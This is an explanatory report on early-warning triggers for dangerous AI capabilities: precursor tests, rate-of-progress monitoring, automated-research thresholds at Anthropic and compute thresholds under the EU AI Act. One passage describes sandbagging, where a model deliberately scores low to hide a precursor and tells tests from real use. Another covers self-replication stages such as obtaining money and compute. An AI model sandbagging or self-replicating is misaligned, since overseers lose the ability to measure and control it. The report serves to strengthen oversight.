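Both companies' policies partly cover internal use. Google requires approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model reaches the relevant capability level. It also intends to assess models throughout development "as appropriate", but its clearest deadline for a full assessment of a new model is the first external release. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly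 analysed. Capability grows by only about one point in 30 days, but that period starts when Anthropic makes the determination, which may be well after its staff start using the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review before internal deployment, which would catch a dangerous model earlier if the tests are good enough.

Outside checks take longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the July date. At the usual pace, the best models would have gained about 4 points in that time. For a government that relies on such reviews, this delay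 is part of the response time.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Testing more often doesn't help if the tests are too easy. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was too capable for the tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons.

Suppose the longest tasks in a set take a skilled person 30 hours. Models with time horizons of 40 hours and 400 hours would both do well on nearly everything, and testers would struggle to tell them apart. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the two models are 13 months of progress apart, twice as long as a 6x interval lasts at growth of 27x a year. An alert threshold therefore has to be in the range where the test can still distinguish models. If the hazard level is above that range, testers need harder tasks. Writing them takes time, and measuring how long skilled people need to complete them takes even longer.

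Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that safety didn't rest on that judgement alone. It had promised to do this for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

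*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged in its safety documentation that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A trigger based only on testing that model would not have fired.

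## Precursor capabilities as triggers

A test for a dangerous ability can detect it only once a model has it. To get earlier notice, testers can look for a *precursor capability*, an ability that normally appears before the dangerous one. For example, before a model can break into well-defended networks, it can presumably find simple flaws in ordinary software. The logical link between the two abilities determines whether a trigger based on the precursor produces misses, false alarms or both.

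### Necessary, sufficient and correlated precursors

A precursor is *necessary* if no model can have the dangerous ability without it. It is *sufficient* if the dangerous ability reliably follows within a stated period, say two years. It is *merely correlated* if models that have it are more likely than others to develop the dangerous ability, but either can appear without the other.

Suppose developers build 20 families of models, and 5 of them become dangerous within two years. Triggers on the three kinds of precursor might then perform like this:

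| Precursor | Families that show it | Dangerous families among them | False alarms | Dangerous families missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Sufficient | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Merely correlated | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

By definition, the necessary precursor appears in all five dangerous families, so testers who measure it reliably will get a warning before each one becomes dangerous. It also appears in ten families that stay harmless. For instance, most cyberattacks require programming skill, but so does ordinary software work, so companies build it into their models whether or not anything dangerous follows.

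The sufficient precursor raises no false alarms, but it misses two families that develop the dangerous capability without it. The correlated precursor raises false alarms and also misses dangerous models. Training compute is an example. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold can overlook small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones.

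A dangerous ability cannot appear before its necessary precursor, but it may follow too soon for policymakers to respond. If a single training run gives a model both abilities, the trigger fires when the danger arrives and the response comes too late, so the case still counts as a miss. Planners therefore also need to know how long the dangerous ability usually takes to follow the precursor. For dangers that have never occurred, they can only base their estimate on similar abilities.

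Many dangers require several abilities at once. If the tests are reliable, a trigger that requires all of them never misses such a danger, and it raises fewer false alarms than a trigger on any one of them. But it fires later, and test errors add up. If each of five tests detects its ability 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five succeed only 77 percent of the time, so the trigger would fail to fire in nearly a quarter of the cases where it should.

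Developers already use tests of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls them bottleneck assessments, because they measure abilities without which a malicious person could not cause severe harm. For biological weapons, the bottlenecks include acquiring materials, fixing laboratory protocols that go wrong and releasing the finished weapon. If a model lacks one or more of these abilities, its developer can argue that it poses little risk.

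METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones, defines a prerequisite task more loosely. An AI that can't do the task "very likely" lacks the dangerous ability, so a few AIs could fail the task and still have the ability. Testers must also show that the model fails even when they make a serious effort to help it succeed, for instance by training it further on the task.

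### Cyberattacks and automated research

Suppose the hazard is a model that can attack well-defended networks without human help. Such a model would ordinarily need to be able to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and avoid detection. Testers often measure the first two skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and find a hidden string. A model can score highly and still be unable to carry out a real attack, because the exercises cover only part of one.

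The necessary skills have improved quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level in its safety framework.

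OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out the highest level, "Critical", in a new model (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 19 August 2026). It therefore went from expecting High to being unable to rule out Critical in at most a little over eight months. By then, the 18-month response in the earlier examples would have been less than half finished.

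For AI research, the hazard could be defined as AI that doubles the pace of progress, which is Anthropic's threshold. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers (described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). The argument depends on the ability to do a junior researcher's whole job being a necessary precursor to that doubling, and it may not be. If AI did half of every researcher's work almost instantly, the pace could double even though no model could replace any employee.

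Short research tasks are a safer choice, since a model that fails at them is unlikely to speed up research much. But success at them gives little indication of when that speed-up will come. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, records that Claude Mythos Preview beat top human performance on every automated research task in the company's suite. On one task, it made a piece of code run 399 times faster, compared with 252 times for Opus 4.5. Yet Anthropic judged, according to the same notes, that the model could not substitute for research staff, especially senior ones, though it was less confident in this judgment than for any earlier model.

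According to Webull, an investor service, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products by August 2026. But Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast, and it said its models did not meet the threshold. Scores on the short tasks had already served as a warning, but once models had mastered those tasks, the scores couldn't show how close the hazard was.

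### Pre-hazard thresholds and yellow lines

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that company frameworks differ in how large a buffer they leave between test results and danger. In METR's template, a developer creates this buffer by setting *pre-hazard thresholds* on cheap benchmarks for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and a model must stay below all of them.

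On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79 percent, o1-preview 73.1 percent and GPT-4o 57.4 percent. METR leaves the threshold blank for the developer to fill in, but says it should be well below all three scores. The developer might choose 45 percent, for example. The developer also has to forecast how much training compute its models would need to pass the threshold, so it can prepare before they do.

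When a model reaches any one threshold, stricter rules apply. The developer notifies its chief executive and an outside auditor, then tests the model thoroughly for dangerous abilities. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting those tests that its security is good enough, it halts further frontier development. Because the first step is only more testing, false alarms do little harm, and the developer can set the thresholds low.

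Under the tougher regime, the developer also publishes two test scores for each dangerous ability. The developer is confident that a model scoring below the first, the *early warning threshold*, lacks the ability. The second, the *hazardous capability indicator*, is its best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. The gap between the two is a safety buffer. If the scores were 50 and 80 percent, and models improved by 20 percentage points a year, the buffer would last 18 months.

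OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines its risk levels by the dangerous abilities themselves. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human help. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) quotes both definitions. A High system needs safeguards before deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

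High is therefore a hazard level for one kind of harm and a precursor to a worse one, though probably not a strictly necessary precursor. A specialised model trained on genetic sequences might help an expert design a new pathogen but be useless to a novice who needs instructions in plain language. METR's template covers such models by making special training on chemical or biological data a separate trigger.

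China has a similar scheme. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" that would warn when a system was approaching a dangerous "red line". Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, built the idea into their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone, where developers deploy them routinely and keep monitoring them. In the yellow zone, developers must strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone they must suspend development or deployment. A scenario that could contribute to an outcome is not always a necessary step towards it, so crossing a yellow line is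 weaker evidence of danger than failing to cross a true bottleneck is evidence of safety.

In July 2025 the laboratory published results for 18 models. None crossed any red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were already in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

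Many yellow-zone safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to models whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are public, the developer can't check who is using the model, filter its answers or take it back, and users can strip out its safety training with a little fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower capability level, and that developers should judge it by what a well-resourced group could get it to do. In effect, the buffer then has to cover whatever users may later add to the model. They also recommend releasing yellow-zone models in stages or only to approved users.

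### Do dangerous abilities give notice?

Precursor triggers work only if dangerous abilities are preceded by detectable warning signs. Early results with large language models cast doubt on this. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called an ability *emergent* if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

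Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 60 to 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent, the score rises from under 1 percent to 3, 11, 35 and 100 percent. If the test gave credit for each symbol, the score would rise in a straight line with p.

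For setting triggers, the two papers conflict less than they seem to. A cyberattack with ten stages that must all succeed is like the ten-symbol answer, so the danger can rise abruptly even if the underlying skills improve smoothly. Testers can detect that improvement earlier by scoring each stage separately. AISI does this for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, since replication may require more than these stages.

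Later researchers tried to predict the jumps. Hu and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each task many times, which revealed tiny success rates that ordinary tests record as zero. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2024) trained small models directly on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when ordinary models would gain it. In some cases they could predict this for models trained with up to four times as much compute, which is about five months of notice if effective compute grows 27x a year.

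### A forecast with false alarms counted

A warning sign is of little use for policy unless someone has counted how often it appears and nothing follows. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports such a count for induction, a model's harmless ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and copy what came next the first time. The precursor is the previous-token head, an internal component that reads the item just before the current one. Earlier research had shown that induction builds on this component.

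Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language, varying only their random starting points. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, ten because they saw a version of the language with no repetition and five because they had only one layer. These negative runs, which real-world monitoring lacks, show whether an alarm goes off when a model will never gain the ability. Howe's rules for choosing a warning signal allowed false alarms on at most 5 percent of negative runs.

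In the 30 ordinary models, induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The precursor crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15 percent of the steps needed to reach induction. A rule based on training loss ranked the models by speed equally well, but it gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. None of the 15 negative models set off an alarm.

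Howe then tried to break his own rule with a "trap" language in which the previous-token head was useful for other reasons, so models developed it whether or not they could learn induction. The precursor alone raised false alarms in all ten blocked models. Combining it with an early improvement in the model's copying removed every false alarm and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice. Programming skill resembles the previous-token head in this test, because companies want it for its own sake.

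The fixed gap of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the gap about 2.3 times as long. A ratio was more reliable. Induction arrived after 1.11 to 1.36 times as many training steps as the warning signal took to cross its threshold. Howe fixed this range in advance and tested it on five new models with a learning rate he had not used before, and all five fell inside it.

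Across the whole project, the right combination of signals raised no false alarms in 33 manufactured negatives. That is encouraging, but if the runs are independent, it is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true false alarm rate of almost 9 percent. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent at the same confidence level would take 59 runs without a false alarm.

Howe studied one ability in small models and says the method is not established for frontier models. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows which internal component comes first. A frontier company typically has one large training run to study instead of dozens, with no blocked versions for comparison. New training methods can also make the calibration unreliable. In separate experiments, the monitors that best avoided false alarms under familiar conditions failed worst when Howe changed the training method.

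Even if the ratio held for a frontier model, it would leave little time to respond. If the warning came on day 60 of a training run, the ability would appear between day 67 and day 82. One to three weeks is enough for a company to pause the run or schedule more tests, but not for a government to write rules or for anyone to build new safeguards.

### Precursors that models skip, hide or all share

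A model might become dangerous without showing the expected precursor. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats but helps an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Two models may also make up for each other's gaps, and a model that fails a test today may pass it with next year's tools. Developers can reduce the problem by listing several routes to the danger and firing the trigger when a model, or a combination of models, has the precursors for any one of them. They can also run simulations in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for most of an attack, with and without AI help. These simulations don't depend on a correct list of bottlenecks, but they take a lot of work and detect the danger later, when the dangerous capability is almost complete.

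A second objection is that a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This especially undermines necessary precursors, because the evidence that one is missing is a low score, which is easier for a model to fake than a high one. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testers can respond by training the model to do its best on the task and by investigating any score that is surprisingly low for a model of its general ability. Reading internal components, as Howe did, might be harder for a model to defeat, but only where researchers know which components to read.

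Finally, a precursor may appear in every new model, so that testing for it no longer distinguishes between them. This has happened with Anthropic's research tasks. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its "low" risk rating for automated research, but noticeably less confidently, after its best tests of this kind stopped showing further gains. A trigger that has fired for every model may still have served its purpose if the response is under way. Developers can make the first set of safeguards standard for all new models and use a harder precursor to trigger the next set. Tests with graded difficulty and partial credit make this easier. But each harder precursor is closer to the hazard level and leaves less time to respond.

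## Triggers based on the rate of progress

Precursor tests and tests for the dangerous ability itself measure what a model can already do. The size of the safety buffer depends on how fast capability grows, so planners can also track that growth. A *rate trigger* fires when an indicator grows faster than a set pace or departs from its trend. It can fire while models are far from any hazard level, but a change of pace takes longer to confirm than a high score.

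### Slope, trend and time left

A *slope trigger* fires when growth passes a fixed pace, say 20 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A *trend trigger* fires when the score rises a set distance above the line that earlier scores followed. A *time-left trigger* divides the remaining distance to the hazard level by the current pace, and fires when the result is no longer than the response time. If x is the current score, it fires when

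(H − x) / g ≤ L

This rearranges the earlier formula, T = H − gL, but g is now the latest estimate of the pace instead of a figure fixed in advance.

Suppose again that the hazard level is 190 and the response takes 18 months. In a slow approach, the best score is 150 and rises steadily by 8 points a year, so it reaches 190 in five years. In a sprint, the best score is 130 when growth jumps from 14 to 40 points a year, so it reaches 190 in 18 months. The table gives the lead time from each trigger if everyone knows the true pace immediately.

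| Trigger | Slow approach | Sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Level: score reaches 169 | 32 months | 6 months |
| Slope: 20 points a year | never fires | 18 months |
| Trend: 4 points above the old line | never fires | 16 months |
| Time left: 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

The slope and trend triggers miss the slow approach because its pace never changes. The level trigger catches it easily, but in the sprint it takes almost a year to fire, which leaves only a third of the time needed to respond.

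The time-left trigger works in both cases, but unlike the slope and trend triggers, it requires a figure for the hazard level, which nobody has. Planners could therefore combine a level trigger with a slope or trend trigger and start the response when either fires, though this would cause more false alarms.

### How long a change of pace stays hidden

In practice, nobody knows the true pace immediately. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on an early version of its index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points. If errors of that size are independent, a pace calculated from two models released two months apart has a standard deviation of 17 points a year, which is larger than the trend of 14 points a year.

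Fitting a line through a year of models, one every two months, cuts the error in the estimated growth rate to about 2 points a year. But a longer window mixes the old pace with the new. If growth doubles from 14 points a year to 28, a line fitted to the past year's scores six months later rises by 21 points a year, so the doubling looks like a 50 percent increase.

A standard way to detect a change sooner is the CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. After each observation, the monitor adds the excess over a reference pace to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so that a slow spell can't hide a later acceleration. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set height, h. In symbols,

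Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

where xₙ is the latest gain and k is the reference pace, usually halfway between the normal pace and the one the monitor wants to detect.

At 14 points a year, the normal gain over two months is 2.3 points. To detect a doubling, the monitor might set k at 3.5 and h at 5. If successive gains are 2, 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5 points, the running total is 0, 0, 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 6. The alarm goes off at the sixth observation, eight months after the pace picked up.

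A higher h means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The usual approximation is

expected delay ≈ ln(A) / I

where A is the average number of observations between false alarms and I is the information that each observation gives about the change. For normally distributed errors, a shift of δ standard deviations gives I = δ²/2. If the shift is one standard deviation and the monitor accepts one false alarm per 100 observations, the delay is 4.6 / 0.5, or about 9 observations. At one observation every two months, that is 18 months, as long as the whole response in the example. A doubling of the ECI's pace would be a shift of about this size if two-month gains had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

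The approximation is most accurate when false alarms are very rare, and here it overestimates the delay. A closer calculation gives about 6 observations, or a year. Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only modestly, because the delay depends on the logarithm of A. By the same approximation, allowing one false alarm per 20 observations instead of one per 100 cuts the delay by about a third. Doubling the size of the shift, δ, cuts it to a quarter.

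Real delays have been about as long. Epoch AI dates the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, but the data behind that finding include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released 19 months later. Part of this delay was due to Epoch AI only launching the index in late 2025, rather than to statistics.

### Evidence of acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress was accelerating on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. It then compared how well each curve, fitted only to earlier results, predicted results over the following six months.

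Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on all measures except WeirdML. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not pin down a precise growth rate. This is a problem for a time-left trigger because curves that fit past data about equally well can give very different dates for reaching the hazard level.

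A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have been training them for those conditions. The measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. A rate trigger for biological weapons that relied on the general index could therefore give a false alarm.

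Anthropic began running its own slope test with Claude Mythos Preview, also in April 2026. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models on AECI, its version of the index, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic's documentation for the model gives a ratio of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model was used as the break between the two lines. The later slope was 28.8 points a year in one fit and 67.4 in another. If the hazard level had been 30 points away, a time-left trigger would have estimated 12.5 months remaining at the lower slope and just over 5 at the higher one.

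Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a single model can't establish a new pace. Anthropic later estimated that it was 5.8 points above a trend line rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the line, within the margin of error. But Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so its score was weak evidence of whether Anthropic's best models would keep up the new pace.

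The time left to respond depends on whether progress has jumped once or its pace has increased. If planners have an 18-month buffer on the AECI trend, a one-off jump of 5.8 points shortens it to 13 months, while a lasting doubling of the pace shortens it to nine. Planners who mistake a jump for a faster pace will rush unnecessarily, and those who make the opposite mistake will finish late.

Later models suggested that the change was lasting. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but the AECI figures are public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates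 that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A government that saw only released models would notice such an acceleration later.

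Some readers doubt that the pace doubled as METR describes. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, it need not lead to further acceleration, but the buffer would still have to be larger while the faster pace lasted.

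OpenAI's pretraining loss shows an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the logarithm of perplexity, a standard way of expressing loss, for 13 OpenAI models. This measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI published the data only in November, so outsiders learned of the change nine months after it began.

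gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied two years' worth of research at once. If that is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

The ECI shows no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output. Capability has also risen without a matching change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). A rate trigger on loss would have missed that 22-point gain, which equals about 19 months of progress at the recent pace. A rate trigger should therefore use at least one measure of pretraining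 and one of finished models.

### Thresholds on the speed of AI research

Faster AI research can itself also be a hazard. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, every other dangerous ability arrives sooner and every existing safety buffer gives less time. In March 2025, Anthropic introduced a separate threshold for this, which it described as "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

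Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate and it is plausible that automated research is substantially responsible. Growth in staff or computing power doesn't count. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is higher.

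The second condition is meant to prevent false alarms from ordinary growth, but it can delay the trigger. When the slope ratio for Mythos Preview was close to or above two, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail but considered the research too sensitive to publish, so the public could not check this conclusion.

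Anthropic also noted that any threshold of this kind lags, because the slope leading up to a model reflects the help its developers got from earlier models. The new model's own effect on research appears only in its successors. By the time the slope doubles, the models responsible have already been in use for months. The words "or expect" in the policy let Anthropic act on a forecast instead.

A possible earlier signal is how much AI speeds up individual researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra of METR explains why this speedup must be much larger than the speedup in overall progress (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

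Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so producing two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times the labour because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI, and by November informal reports had reached about twelve times. Cotra estimates that a gain of less than twelve times would be enough to double the rate of progress. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling would take a gain of about forty times, roughly ten times what it then observed. METR's findings fit Cotra's estimate better if AI caused most of the acceleration, and METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of it.

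Self-reports are weak evidence, though. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey by Anthropic provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR asked the company to report other evidence that could serve as a leading indicator.

The measurements are also less precise than a threshold of exactly two requires. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

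In early November, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. To avoid such disputes, a policy can state how certain the evidence must be. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is enough to trigger a rule that requires only the upper end to reach two. It does not trigger a rule that requires the lower end to reach two, which could delay the response to a real doubling by many months.

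### A baseline that moves

A threshold of "twice the normal pace" also depends on what counts as normal. Suppose the pace of progress rises by half every year, from 14 points a year to 21, then 32, then 47. If the trigger compares each year's pace with the previous year's, the ratio is always 1.5 and the trigger never fires, even though the pace has more than tripled. Over the same period, the buffer needed for an 18-month response grows from 21 points to 71.

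Trend triggers have the same weakness if someone keeps refitting the trend line, because each fast year raises the trend that the next year is compared with. A trigger that compares every year with the original 14 points would fire in the third year. Bank regulators have a similar problem with the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares lending with its own long-run trend.

Anthropic's baseline avoids most of this drift by excluding progress that depended significantly on AI, but someone has to decide when AI's help became significant. METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already making progress 10 percent faster during that period, the unaided pace was lower than METR's baseline, and measuring against it raises the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1.

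Anthropic's baseline can still rise when human researchers make the breakthroughs. If they sustained 20 points a year over three model generations, AI would have to raise the pace to 40 points a year to meet the threshold. This baseline makes sense for detecting AI that speeds up its own development, but not for deciding how large a safety buffer should be, because faster progress leaves less time to respond whether people or AI cause it.

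The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead tied the baseline to a fixed year. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement was to cause a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This baseline can't drift, but a fivefold increase is a very late signal. If the normal pace is 14 points a year, a fivefold increase would make it 70 points a year, and an 18-month response would need a buffer of 105 points.

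## Compute thresholds and notice before training

Testers can't measure a model's abilities until it exists, but the company building it knows the size of the training run earlier, because it has to reserve chips, electricity and money in advance. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore based their main rules for advanced AI on *compute thresholds*, so that the rules apply to models whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

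*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for this approach. Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, companies can easily count the compute they use, and outsiders can in principle check the count. But compute is an imperfect guide to risk, so the paper recommends using the threshold only as a first filter. A company that crosses it would notify the regulator, testers would examine the model, and their results would help decide which protections the model needs.

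In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued against relying on compute thresholds. She wrote that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. She also pointed out that the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations was too high to cover any model in use at the time.

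### How much warning a training run gives

The lead time includes any notice before the run starts, the run itself, and the further training and testing before anyone uses the model. The length of the run depends on the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for training compute:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the share of that speed the run actually achieves. Dividing C by the product of N, H and U gives L. In one example, the Commission puts the top speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that a run achieves half of it. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 117 days on 20,000 chips but only 23 days on 100,000. As companies build bigger clusters, the same threshold gives less warning.

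If a company uses the smaller cluster, tells the regulator on the day it starts training, and spends two months on further training and tests after the main run, the regulator has about six months. That is long enough to book outside testers or tighten security before there are finished weights to steal, but the 18-month response in the earlier examples would be a year late.

Lawmakers can gain that year by setting the threshold below the hazard level, so that weaker models cross it first. If effective compute grows 27x a year, the threshold has to be 27 times lower. For a danger that begins at 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

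### Europe: notice within two weeks

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

Under the guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold. If it is under, they must keep monitoring their compute use in case later training pushes the model over it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

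A developer can estimate total training compute from planned chip use or from the model's design. For many language models, the total number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what a given amount of compute can produce.

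The notice has to contain the estimate and the method behind it. It has to describe what the model will be able to do only if the developer wants to argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. In that case the Commission expects evidence such as forecasts of benchmark scores. The Commission may therefore get its most useful early information from developers who claim this exception.

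Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer automatically has to test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Contesting the classification doesn't suspend these duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. But the rules contain no waiting period, so a developer can notify the Commission and start training on the same day. On 20,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 12 days, and a notice sent on the last permitted day could arrive after the run has finished.

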